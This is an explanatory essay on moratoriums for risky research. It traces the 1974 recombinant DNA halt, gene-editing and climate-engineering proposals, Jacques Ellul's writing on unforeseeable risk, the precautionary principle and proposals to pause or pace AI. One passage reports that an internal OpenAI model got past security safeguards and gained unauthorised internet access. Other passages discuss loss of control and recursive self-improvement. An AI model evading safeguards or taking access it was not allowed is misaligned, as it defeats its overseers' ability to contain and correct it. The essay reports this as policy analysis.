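# Moratoriums on risky technological research, from Jacques Ellul to proposals to pause AI

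## What is a moratorium on research, and what is it meant to control?

A moratorium on research is a temporary halt to a line of work, usually to give people time to find out how dangerous the work is or how to do it safely. In July 1974 eleven scientists in the United States published a letter in the journal *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material from different organisms joined together in a laboratory. Scientists around the world complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

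People have called for halts to human cloning, some work on flu viruses, gene-edited babies, climate engineering and advanced AI. They often misunderstand one another because they use "moratorium" for arrangements that have little in common and mean different things by the "control" they hope to gain.

The legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, they reviewed twelve moratoriums in diplomacy and science and found earlier scholarship confused even about the definition. The word goes back to Roman law, where an emperor could grant a debtor more time to pay. Adopting a moratorium likewise postpones a decision. When it ends, the work may resume as before, resume under limits, or stop for good. In debates about AI, the usual word for a moratorium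 is "pause".

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end. Barbara Prainsack, who studies science policy at the University of Vienna, observes that governments and scientists tend to choose a moratorium when they don't object to a technology in principle but need time, either to learn when it would be safe or to decide whether to prohibit some uses of it. That describes most research moratoriums fairly well, though people who want the research ended permanently can support the same halt. Herzog and Parson also found moratoriums that serve to stake out a position in a conflict of principle, or to help negotiators reach a deal. For instance, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and a freeze on those claims has underpinned the continent's government for decades without settling who owns what. A research moratorium has a harder task because it must manage a hazard, which can't be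 negotiated with as rival countries can.

Regulation lets research continue under conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law limits how quickly AI models can improve themselves, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard points out.

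Pacing, which slows a line of work without stopping it, falls between regulation and a moratorium. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but still asked the industry to slow down. In the same essay he announced a waiting period at Anthropic, which The Straits Times describes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. After finishing a new top-level model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. This is a two-week moratorium on one use of one model, but AI development as a whole continues, so "pacing" is the better word.

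### Four choices in the design of a moratorium

Whoever designs a moratorium has to settle what stops, who stops it, how far the halt reaches and what ends it.

A moratorium can halt research, development or use. The 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. In 2019, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and others called for a narrower moratorium on heritable gene editing, meaning changes to sperm, eggs or embryos that a child would inherit. Their proposal, reported in MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global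 moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), covered the use of such editing to make children but not laboratory research.

Research is easy to distinguish from use when use means the birth of a child, but much harder to distinguish in climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate to offset warming. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen moratorium proposals in this field. All of them cover large-scale deployment, the strictest would stop even the smallest field experiments, and a few are so vague that they could cover computer models. Some try to separate research that only informs from research that builds a capability, but give little guidance on how to tell them apart.

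The same difficulty is worse for AI. The candidates for a halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include training new models, research on better algorithms, and the manufacture of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping more than one of these because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were halted. The proposal's backers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because they think AI would otherwise keep advancing through better algorithms.

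Researchers may impose a moratorium on themselves, as they did in 1974 and again when virologists suspended their own experiments on H5N1 bird flu, the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*. A funder can impose one by withholding money. A state can impose one on its own armed forces, and Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, uses the word for a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. Many states can also agree to a moratorium by treaty. Herzog and Parson note that a group that restrains itself usually has only persuasion to keep its members in line, while an outside authority may be able to use funding or law.

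A moratorium's legal force doesn't determine how many researchers it covers. When the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, it could withhold grants from the researchers it funded but could only ask others to join the pause. The 1974 letter was addressed to researchers everywhere but had no binding force. In 2013 the members of an international agreement on dumping at sea adopted a legally binding amendment against engineering the oceans to alter the climate, with an exception for legitimate research, but neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the agreement. A binding rule that leaves out two of the countries most able to do the work may achieve less than a voluntary request that everyone follows.

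An exit condition is whatever must happen before a moratorium lifts. Herzog and Parson distinguish a fixed period, an event in the outside world, and a decision procedure such as a majority vote, and these can be combined. The 2019 gene-editing call combined a fixed period, for which five years "might be appropriate", with agreement on an international framework.

Badly written exit conditions can turn a moratorium into a ban that nobody voted for. In 1982 the countries in the International Whaling Convention paused commercial whaling pending an assessment of whale stocks, and a commentary in the law and policy journal Just Security describes the result today as a de facto ban. *SRM bans and moratoria*, published by SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, gives gene therapy on human eggs, sperm and embryos as another case in which the conditions were too onerous or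 too undefined for anyone to meet. "Until there is good governance" is a typical example of a badly written condition, because people who all want good governance may still disagree about what it is.

Some scientists dislike the word "moratorium" because it sounds too vague, others because it sounds too strict. The codirector of a World Health Organization committee on gene editing dismissed "a vague moratorium" as no answer. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* describes this as unfair, since the 2019 proposal was quite specific. David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter and later chaired two international summits on gene editing, said in an interview quoted by The Hastings Center that the summits deliberately avoided the word because people associate it with "very firm rules". Both objections apply only to particular designs, since drafters can make a moratorium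 as firm or as loose as they choose.

### Known risks, unknown risks and uncertainty

The usefulness of the time a moratorium provides depends on the kind of danger. A known risk is a possible harm that someone can name, even if nobody can say how likely it is. An unknown risk is a harm that nobody has thought of, or could have thought of, when the work begins. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, a critic of modern technology, treated unforeseeable effects as a separate category.

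People can identify a harm without being able to measure its probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains that people can insure against an outcome whose probability they can determine. For example, a shipper who knows that one cargo in a hundred sinks can build the loss into the price of freight. People cannot make this calculation under uncertainty. Knight used the distinction to explain why businesses make profits, which he thought came from uncertainty.

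The difference matters just as much for research. Suppose a line of work promises some benefit, and the accident people fear would do a thousand times as much damage. The expected benefit outweighs the expected harm only if the chance of the accident is below one in a thousand. Knowing only that the chance is small therefore doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile. Some decision theorists would reply that a person can always assign a probability as a measure of belief. But if sensible people's estimates range from one in a hundred to one in a million, some estimates will justify the work and others won't.

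Berg and colleagues faced a known risk under Knight's uncertainty. The bacterium in their experiments, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new genes might spread through human, animal or plant populations. They could describe this harm quite precisely, but they had few experimental data and acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many arguments about dangerous research also concern known risks whose probability has not been measured, and they go wrong when one side assumes that a known risk has been measured or the other assumes that an unmeasured risk is imaginary.

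Time helps with a known risk because researchers know what to test. The 1974 letter accordingly asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards during the halt. A halt also protects against unknown risks while it lasts, but no one can write a condition for ending it that refers to a danger nobody has thought of. A halt broad enough to cover such dangers may also stop the experiments that would have revealed them.

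### Four meanings of control

A person who calls a technology "under control" may mean that people can predict what it will do, contain its effects, reverse any damage, or stop the project when they choose. In practice, people can have some of these abilities without the others.

Prediction and containment can substitute for each other. Berg and colleagues thought that the properties of the new molecules "cannot be completely predicted in advance", but they did not demand complete prediction before work resumed. They required either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate methods for preventing the molecules' spread. An organism that cannot leave the laboratory can have unexpected properties without endangering anyone outside.

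The ability to reverse harm matters most when the other abilities fail, but some harm cannot be undone once it is discovered. In 2018, the public learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became two baby girls. Stopping such work can prevent further births, but the edits cannot be removed from the girls, who may pass them on.

In 2026, Business Standard reported, an internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI had its AI under control in the sense that it could stop the project, but not in the sense that it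 had contained the model.

### Terms for the AI case

Developers make today's AI models through training runs, which are long computations on very large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so today's frontier models will be ordinary next year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* stresses that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop a dangerous capability. Prediction is therefore AI developers' weakest form of control, and they often learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

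Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The word is commonly used more loosely to mean machines more intelligent than the smartest humans, as in Das (2025), *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. American official documents have recently begun to use it more loosely still. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told the US government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence therefore deals with the AI models that companies are building and selling now.

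Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each model helps build the next one faster, people have less time to study each one, and Amodei fears that the process could outpace their ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds a short delay to each round of this process.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, so both containment and the power to stop have failed. Altman and Brockman also worry that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that faithfully pursues what people want, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The off switch could still work perfectly, but people would have no good way of judging when to use it.

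As of December 2026, AI models outperform people in more and more fields and do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They cannot yet do this without human help, though Amodei thinks they may soon be able to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them.

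## What did Ellul say about risks that nobody can foresee?

Jacques Ellul thought it typical of modern technology that people end up where AI developers are when they discover what a model can do only after building it. Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux, studied law and became a university teacher. According to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, he read Marx as a student, found an explanation for his father's long unemployment there, and converted to Christianity in 1932. In 1940 the Vichy government dismissed him for hostile remarks and for having a foreign-born father, so he farmed sheep and potatoes and worked with the Resistance. He gave up on national politics in 1947 because he had concluded that it could not change society, but he kept campaigning locally.

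Ellul's friend, the geographer Bernard Charbonneau, first drew his attention to technology as a force that was remaking society. Ellul called this force "technique", by which he meant all the methods, in any field, that people have worked out rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. Nuclear reactors, assembly lines, bureaucracies and advertising campaigns all belong to technique. Ellul (1983), in *Ellul and Technique*, insists that nobody should equate technique with machines, or even with a collection of machines, methods and products. In his view, it was no longer one factor in a society that otherwise ran on other principles.

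Ellul discussed unforeseeable risk most fully in *The Technological Bluff* (1988, English translation 1990), the last of his three main books on technique. The title misleads English readers because Ellul used "technology" to mean talk about technique. The bluff is to promise that technique will cure unemployment and poverty while leaving out the costs. Ellul did not deny that machines work, but he argued that people cannot keep the machines' good effects without the bad ones. For example, American factories cleaned their smoke so well that they removed the solids that had kept acids from forming, which caused acid rain.

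### Three kinds of effects

Ellul sorts the effects of every technical advance into desired, foreseen and unforeseen. Desired effects are what the engineers are after, such as reaching a pool of oil 3,000 yards down. Foreseen effects are unwanted but known in advance. He recalls a surgeon's remark that an operation replaces one infirmity with another, less serious one. He accepts weighing known risks like these, as when a doctor uses a harmful drug because its benefit is larger than the harm.

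Some unforeseen effects are changes that people expect without knowing what form they will take. Large housing blocks were bound to alter how their residents lived, but the art historian Pierre Francastel and the architect Le Corbusier came to opposite conclusions about how. Other effects surprise everyone although someone could have foreseen them. Nobody knew when a tanker like the *Torrey Canyon* would run aground and spill its oil, but sooner or later one was going to. The damage that modern boat traffic did to the walls of Venice was also foreseeable. Ellul blames a refusal to look for bad news, and he calls the comforting slogan that the worst is the least certain "the best pillow for sloth".

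Ellul's main example of effects that nobody could have foreseen is farming. Cutting down forest to plant cotton and corn looked like progress from every point of view. But the crops destroyed the structure of the soil, and after thirty or forty years some of the land turned to dust and blew away, as happened in the United States around 1930. By the time the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was promoting corn in the early 1960s, agronomists knew the danger and many opposed him. The planting still went ahead for a while, and he gave way only in December 1963, after three years of argument. So a halt that only gives people time to learn about a risk may not be enough, because they can learn of a danger and go ahead anyway.

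Most of Ellul's other cases come from chemistry. He writes that the insecticide DDT was considered harmless to warm-blooded animals from 1941 to 1951. Evidence of harm was found by accident in 1951, and more followed from 1958. By 1965 the average American had twelve parts per million of DDT in the body, but strict controls came only in 1969. Thalidomide, a drug that caused thousands of infant deaths and deformities, had been tested on animals for six years. Ellul argues that no amount of care could solve the problem entirely, since animal tests can't reveal psychological effects and no trial lasts long enough to show what a drug does over decades or to the next generation.

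Thalidomide fits Ellul's argument less well than DDT does. He himself says that the claim that nobody had been negligent was a defence put forward "to save the face of science". People could have thought of testing the drug on pregnant animals without imagining the particular deformities, so the case may belong with Venice and the tankers. Whether people could not have foreseen a risk or did not try to depends on how hard they looked, and after a disaster those responsible have a strong reason to say they could not have foreseen it.

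Ellul partly agreed with optimists who say that people correct bad effects once they come to light. He was "not unduly afraid" of pollution or pesticides and expected solutions to both. But he thought each round of correction brought a harder problem and a more expensive remedy, and that some effects could not be corrected. The futurist Alvin Toffler had written in 1970 that people could presumably monitor and prevent any salt damage from Egypt's Aswan Dam, since it would not happen overnight. By 1973, in Ellul's account, the dam was already irreversibly disrupting life along the whole Nile valley. Pesticides posed a different problem because insects had responded to them by becoming more fertile and more resistant, so farmers who stopped spraying would face a plague.

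From such cases he drew the general principle that the number of unpredictable effects grows with technical progress. The evidence for this is weaker than he supposed, because he refused to draw up statistics and relied on what he called significant facts, counting the disasters and leaving out the techniques that caused no unexpected harm. Geoffrey Bromiley, who translated the book, concedes in his preface that Ellul may be wrong on some of the details. The cases do show that serious harm has come from techniques that careful people thought safe, sometimes after decades of use. This makes unknown risk a real problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem grows with every advance.

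### Why he wanted foresight instead of forecasts

In his next chapter, Ellul argues that better forecasting can't turn unforeseeable harms into foreseeable ones. He says that ten years after the Club of Rome's computer-based report on the limits to growth, events had disproved its forecasts one after another, and that every expert prediction of the oil price made in 1974, 1977, 1980 and 1983 proved false. He distinguishes this unpredictability, which remains however carefully people look, from carelessness, as when the industry built tankers of 500,000 tons after experienced sailors had warned that those above 350,000 tons were hard to steer and stop.

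Some risks can't be foreseen partly because forecasters don't know enough about the present. After the reactor accident at Chernobyl in 1986, Ellul heard French, German and Italian experts disagree about what dose of radiation was dangerous. The Germans put it about 30 percent lower than the French did. Thirty years earlier, France had used a limit roughly as strict as the German one, and he says it raised the limit when it decided to build reactors. Any forecast of the harm from a reactor accident would have depended on these disputed limits. In other cases, there is too much information for any person or committee to put together.

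Ellul, following the sociologist Edgar Morin, says a deeper obstacle to forecasting is that nobody can imagine an invention before it exists. An innovation starts as a deviation, becomes a tendency if it succeeds, and may end up as the norm, by which point it has changed the rules from which the forecaster was extrapolating. Forecasters cope by holding nearly everything constant. They can predict that a country will have a certain airport in ten years, but not how the rest of the country will have changed. Ellul adds, following the philosopher Dominique Janicaud, that forecasting fails altogether once a system becomes powerful enough.

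Ellul's claim that economic and technical forecasts are "always inaccurate" goes too far, since he correctly predicted nuclear power in 1950 and was proud of it. But he admits that in 1977 he expected computers to stop improving much, because they were already fast enough for any useful purpose. His mixed record shows that forecasts are unreliable, which is enough to support his argument.

Ellul's alternative is "foresight", which means preparing for the worst case because prediction is impossible. He draws on Patrick Lagadec, a French writer on industrial disasters, whose book *La Civilisation du risque* (1981) described "major technological risk". Insurance suits the accidents of private life, which are many, small and regular, but it works badly for an oil spill or a disaster like the one at Bhopal, in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Lagadec also objected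 to judging dangerous installations by their past safety, because a single serious accident can overturn the statistics.

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose an installation has run for 10,000 days without a catastrophe. If the true chance of one were 3 in 10,000 each day, a clean record would still turn up about one time in twenty. At the same rate, a catastrophe within the next thirty years would be almost certain. A good record therefore rules out a large daily chance of catastrophe but is little evidence against a small one. Engineers have other evidence, such as how often individual valves and pumps fail, but it covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

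Ellul concludes that people should treat the worst as probable. He argues that probabilities are no longer very informative, and also that the worst has become more likely because high risks are accumulating. The second reason is itself a forecast, so it is hard to reconcile with the first. The idea works better as a rule for planning, in which whoever builds something very dangerous should have a response ready for its worst failure, whatever the odds. His own example is modest. Many nuclear power stations were nearing the end of their intended lifespan of about thirty years, and someone ought to have decided what to do with them.

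Foresight in this sense means preparing institutions, training and plans for a society that already lives, as he puts it, within a ring of volcanoes. It doesn't require anybody to stop anything. It somewhat resembles risk management, the profession of identifying hazards and limiting them, but Compagnon (2014), in *From Risk Management to Democratic Governance of the Development of Technique*, uses Ellul to attack that profession. Managers claim to hold risks within reasonable bounds, while some environmental risks remain totally unknown and technological change looks inevitable. Compagnon thinks these two facts undermine the possibility of governing risk democratically. Citizens can't vote on a danger that nobody has described, and they have no real vote if the technology will arrive regardless. The first point is hard to answer, but it doesn't apply to known risks, and Ellul himself describes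 pesticide makers who screened seven or eight thousand compounds a year and brought one to production after seven or eight years of tests. The second depends on whether people really are unable to stop a technology.

### The rule against absolute risk

Ellul approves of a set of questions that he takes from Meadows, a lead author of the Club of Rome report, about what side effects an invention will have, what social changes it will require and what new limit society will run into next. But he says that nobody can answer them, so he offers a principle that doesn't depend on the answers. If a venture carries a considerable potential risk, even one that is far off or that people cannot normally foresee, "the course of wisdom is not to undertake it."

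Read literally, this forbids almost everything, because Ellul has just argued that every technique has effects nobody can foresee. It is also a reason not to halt a technology, since he says that withdrawing a product from sale only leads to more unforeseeable effects. If so, the cautious choice carries unknown risks too. A farmer who gives up pesticides, for example, cannot be sure what the insects will do. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a risk is "considerable" if nobody can say what it is.

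The rule makes more sense if people judge the technique by its power and by whether its effects are reversible, without trying to name the harm in advance. That reading fits what Ellul says about Janicaud and power, and the stricter statement he makes two pages later. He writes that as people know less about the results of their innovations and find remedies harder to come by, little more is needed to bring them "face to face with an absolute risk". He therefore considers any development totally reprehensible if it infinitely increases a risk that is "hypothetical but absolute". He remarks that he had never said this before.

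Ellul doesn't formally define "absolute" in the book. His examples are the hydrogen bomb, chemical intervention in people and computer systems that might control whole populations. He worries that nobody can guarantee that an absolute government would never use them, so he is concerned with deliberate misuse as much as accident. In each case, nobody would be left in a position to repair the damage. A rule against such risks is far narrower than general advice against risky ventures, since it doesn't cover detergents or new medicines. It is also easier to defend, because doctors can weigh the harm from a bad drug against the good that other drugs do, but a loss that ends everything leaves no later gains to weigh against it. However, Ellul gives no way of telling a serious hypothesis from an idle one, and someone can always imagine an absolute disaster. The philosopher Hans Jonas and the drafters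 of the precautionary principle worked harder on that problem.

Some readers miss the rule. Charles (2024), in *Ellul on Ethics*, reread the three books on technology and reported that two of them do not mention ethics or morality. He is right that none of them has a chapter on ethics, and Ellul likes to claim that he analyses facts without passing judgment. But his phrase "totally reprehensible" is a moral judgment.

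Ellul said less about machines that escape their makers' control. In a footnote he set aside the unpredictability that would come from technical instruments becoming autonomous, "as in the story of the robot revolt", saying that machines are only machines and that none can think or create. He then qualified this, noting a tendency toward autonomy and quoting a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn and Wiener expected computers to learn from experience as they became better at programming themselves, using methods that "may defy the understanding of the human designer". Ellul thought the uncertainty was greater here than anywhere else, but he did not pursue the subject. The prediction he quoted fairly describes today's AI models, which learn from data and work in ways their developers cannot fully explain. His own claim that machines cannot create has held up less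 well.

### How far he supported moratoriums

Ellul's one explicit endorsement of a moratorium is also in a footnote, the first in the book's opening chapter. It concerns genetic engineering, in which he includes cloning, test-tube fertilisation and surrogate motherhood as well as the altering of genes. He says readers should note the warning by Jacques Testart, the biologist behind France's first test-tube baby, that the field carries great risks and that "we need to fix limits for it and declare a moratorium." Ellul does not say how long the halt should last, who should impose it or what would end it.

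He went further on nuclear energy. He thought the evidence on low doses of radiation was contradictory, but that a dangerous and irreversible build-up was a real possibility, which would make people stop all nuclear research and application if they were "in the least bit rational". This is a call for a ban, since he mentions no condition under which the work might resume. He acted on this view to some extent. *Technique and Control* dates his environmental campaigning from 1968 and lists opposition to the spread of nuclear plants as part of it. Bernard-Maugiron, in *Bernard Charbonneau & Jacques Ellul*, describes the two friends defending their corner of south-west France against developers and "nucléocrates", with mixed success.

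In his writing on artificial reproduction, Ellul instead objects to what the technique does when it works as intended, so no amount of safety research would answer this objection. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ellul & Charbonneau contre la fabrication de l'homme-machine* reprints a passage from his book *Ce que je crois* (1987), which begins with a bioethics conference held two years earlier. Ellul describes two camps there, one defending freedom and the other traditional morality. He offers a third view, that love is the product of a very long human development that joined sex to responsibility, a shared life and the birth of children.

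Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of technology critics in Grenoble, call Testart an arsonist turned fireman and quote with approval an old slogan about emptying the laboratories. They think a scientist who regrets his results and asks for limits has not drawn the necessary conclusions from his own research. Ellul shared much of the group's wider outlook, but his footnote shows that he was willing to side with Testart on this point.

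A temporary halt does answer one of Ellul's oldest complaints. Vandenbroeck, in *Société technicienne*, quotes a passage from Ellul's first book on technique, which says that modern problems press so hard that people use a remedy as soon as they find it and have no time to measure its repercussions. A moratorium would provide some of that time. But in his own examples, the damage from corn could not show itself for twenty-five or thirty years, and it took ten years of use to raise the alarm about DDT. Both harms came to light through large-scale use, so a short halt would have missed them. It would have given researchers a chance to find foreseeable harms, such as those that better animal tests might catch, and on Ellul's account there are plenty of those.

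### Whether people can stop a technique

Ellul writes that following his rule would require "full mastery of the situation and disbelief in progress", and that "there is no chance that it will ever be applied." He argues that the benefits of a technique are immediate, concrete and shared by nearly everyone, while the harms come years later, have no obvious cause and often fall on a few people. By the time the damage is plain, companies and governments have invested too much to stop, so they pay compensation. An engineer at one of the most polluting factories in France told him that cows grazing nearby sometimes died, and that paying the farmers was much cheaper than installing better equipment. Governments could impose a halt, but they mostly speed things up because they believe that growth depends on research.

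Vandenbroeck applies this to AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it called for a six-month moratorium on giant AI experiments. She writes that nothing came of it, as Ellul and the theologian Paul Tillich could no doubt have predicted. Ellul's theory would lead one to expect the moratorium to fail, but its failure does little to confirm the theory. One would also expect it to fail if the letter was unpersuasive or came from people with no power to enforce it.

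Critics call the theory deterministic, meaning that it leaves human choice with no real influence. The charge has a basis in Ellul's second book on technique, which described technique as an organism that depends only on itself and maps its own route. *Technique and Control* quotes the passage and objects that he plays down the role of the governments and companies that pay for innovation. The Allied armies' need for artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer, and the US Department of Defense built the network that grew into the internet. Institutions that start and fund a technology can also cut it off, which they could hardly do if it ran entirely by itself.

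In his foreword Ellul denies being an enemy of technique, saying that opposing it would be as absurd as opposing an avalanche or cancer. He had wanted to be a watchman, and wrote his first book so that people could react and master technique before it escaped them. As late as the early 1980s he thought new techniques might serve a freer society if a political and economic revolution came with them. He had also hoped that computers could trace the bad effects of technique to their sources so that people could correct them. By 1986 he judged that it was too late and that the technical system had "definitively escaped from control by the human will".

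Ellul held that people had once had a choice and had missed it. This is a historical claim that evidence can count against, and it is less sweeping than determinism. He didn't hold to it consistently, because at the end of his discussion of foresight he calls it "our only chance of survival", and there is no point in urging foresight on people who cannot act. Rognon (2023) argues that reading the sociology without the Christian ethics amputates the work, since Ellul marks out a path of hope in the face of the planetary suicide he foretells. This answers the charge that he was a fatalist about how to live, but not the claim that the system as a whole is out of control, which is the one that matters for a moratorium.

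The best test of his argument is his own example of aerosol sprays and refrigerators, which gave off gases that were not toxic but were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Ellul asked whether anyone could even conceive of stopping the manufacture of aerosols when the industrial and social complex behind them was too important to be called into question. A footnote in the same chapter records that a conference in Vienna in 1985 had been fruitless, but that countries had signed an agreement in Montreal in 1987. Within a few years governments were stopping the production he had treated as unstoppable, and they went on to tighten the agreement, known as the Montreal Protocol, until it had phased out nearly all production of the chlorofluorocarbons responsible.

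But Ellul was partly right. Spray cans are still on sale because governments stopped only an ingredient, and manufacturers found other gases to use. Among the replacements for chlorofluorocarbons were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut those back too. Ellul had said that people might improve such products but would only bring on further effects. Governments also acted after scientists had found the damage, when the risk and its cause were known. Khrushchev's retreat on corn and the American controls on DDT, both of which Ellul reports, followed the same pattern.

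Ellul predicted that nobody would ever forgo a promising technique before the harm appeared. The clearest evidence against this is the recombinant DNA halt of 1974, when scientists put off experiments because of a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated, which is close to what his rule recommends. The scientists were few, they could resume once they had safeguards, and they had not yet built an industry on the work. Ellul cites an argument for why these conditions matter. Jean-Jacques Salomon, a scholar of science policy, held that society must set its rules early, before interests are in place and competition makes the rules impossible to apply. Together, the cases suggest that people can stop a technique, and that it is easiest either at the very beginning or once there is proof of damage and an available substitute.

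Ellul also allowed that lack of money, rather than wisdom, could slow technique. Technique grows faster than the economy that pays for it, so eventually someone has to choose what to fund. He notes that in September 1987 the president of France's state electricity company admitted that the country had too much generating capacity and should slow its nuclear programme. A year earlier, after Chernobyl, the authorities had been reassuring the public.

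Ellul proposed an ethic of non-power for people who could go on and have to decide whether to. Non-power means choosing not to do everything one can, and it differs from powerlessness because only someone who has a power can decline to use it. Vandenbroeck quotes the rule it opposes, which Ellul called the major law of the age: people inevitably use whatever is technical once they have it in their hands. Her examples of resistance are contemplation, prayer, slowness and personal relationships, all inefficient by definition. Ferraz (2024), in *A Ética do não-poder de Jacques Ellul*, reads non-power alongside Pope Francis's letters on the environment as a way out of rule by technical logic, and Rognon (2025), in *Frente a crise ecológica, o desafio do não-poder*, applies it to the ecological crisis.

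A moratorium calls for the same restraint, but usually with the expectation that the work can resume later. Non-power doesn't depend on that expectation, so it could justify leaving a technique alone permanently, even if every test found no harm. Its weakness is that it binds only those who accept it. Ellul trusted local action and had little faith in national or global campaigns, and a laboratory that gives up dangerous work on his principles cannot stop other laboratories from doing it.

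## What rule could tell us when to stop?

Ellul's rule against absolute risk is hard to use because he gave no way to tell whether a feared disaster is a serious possibility. Any rule for stopping research has this problem, since people must apply it before they know how dangerous the work is. Waiting for proof is too late if nobody can undo the harm, but halting research on every suspicion would stop nearly all of it.

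### Putting the bad forecast first

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued on ethical grounds that people's power to act had outgrown their power to foresee the results, and that their ignorance was itself a reason for restraint. He expanded the argument into a book, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) says scholars generally credit the book with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never mentions the principle by name.

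Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, proposes giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He reasons that the stakes are enormous and that predictions are too poor to show which prophecy is right. He also thinks fear teaches people what is worth protecting, because they recognise what they do not want much sooner than what they want. But few people fear for distant descendants as they fear for their own lives, so Jonas considers it a duty to imagine a ruined or degraded humanity and then to let oneself be moved by it.

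This rests on an axiom, which Jonas does not prove, that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Few projects could end humanity, so the rule would be narrow if it covered only "existence", but "essence" makes it much wider. Jonas was thinking partly of biotechnology that might distort human nature, and people disagree about what human nature is and whether a given technique would damage it.

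Jonas uses imagined disasters to help people discover moral principles, a more modest use than his critics sometimes suppose, and for that purpose a disaster only has to be possible. Justifying a halt to a particular experiment takes more than possibility, but Jonas doesn't say how much more. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he writes that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them when it doesn't arrive. This is fair to the alarmists, but it gives no way to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm.

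Jonas also wondered whether only a benevolent tyranny, or a "noble lie" told to the public, could impose the austerity he thought necessary. Dinneen reads these passages as part of Jonas's warning, meant to frighten readers into changing willingly before force becomes the only option. Even so, they show how a politics of fear could lead to tyranny or deception if people took the bad forecast as settled.

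### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a milder idea in 1992, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the conference's declaration, governments may not put off cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists are not yet certain. Philosophers call this weak precaution, because it rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require anyone to act.

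The best-known strong version came from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. The Wingspread Statement, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires an open, democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

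The two versions would have applied very differently to the recombinant DNA experiments of 1974. Under Principle 15, a government could have rejected the proposed halt as too costly, but not merely because nobody had demonstrated the danger. The Wingspread Statement would have required some precaution, and the scientists who wanted to do the experiments would have had to make the case that the work was safe.

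The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, since everybody already agrees that action need not wait for absolute proof. The history of asbestos regulation suggests otherwise. Regulators repeatedly disregarded evidence that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that weak precaution restricts how officials may decide. They can't use a method that requires numerical probabilities if lacking those probabilities would leave them doing nothing.

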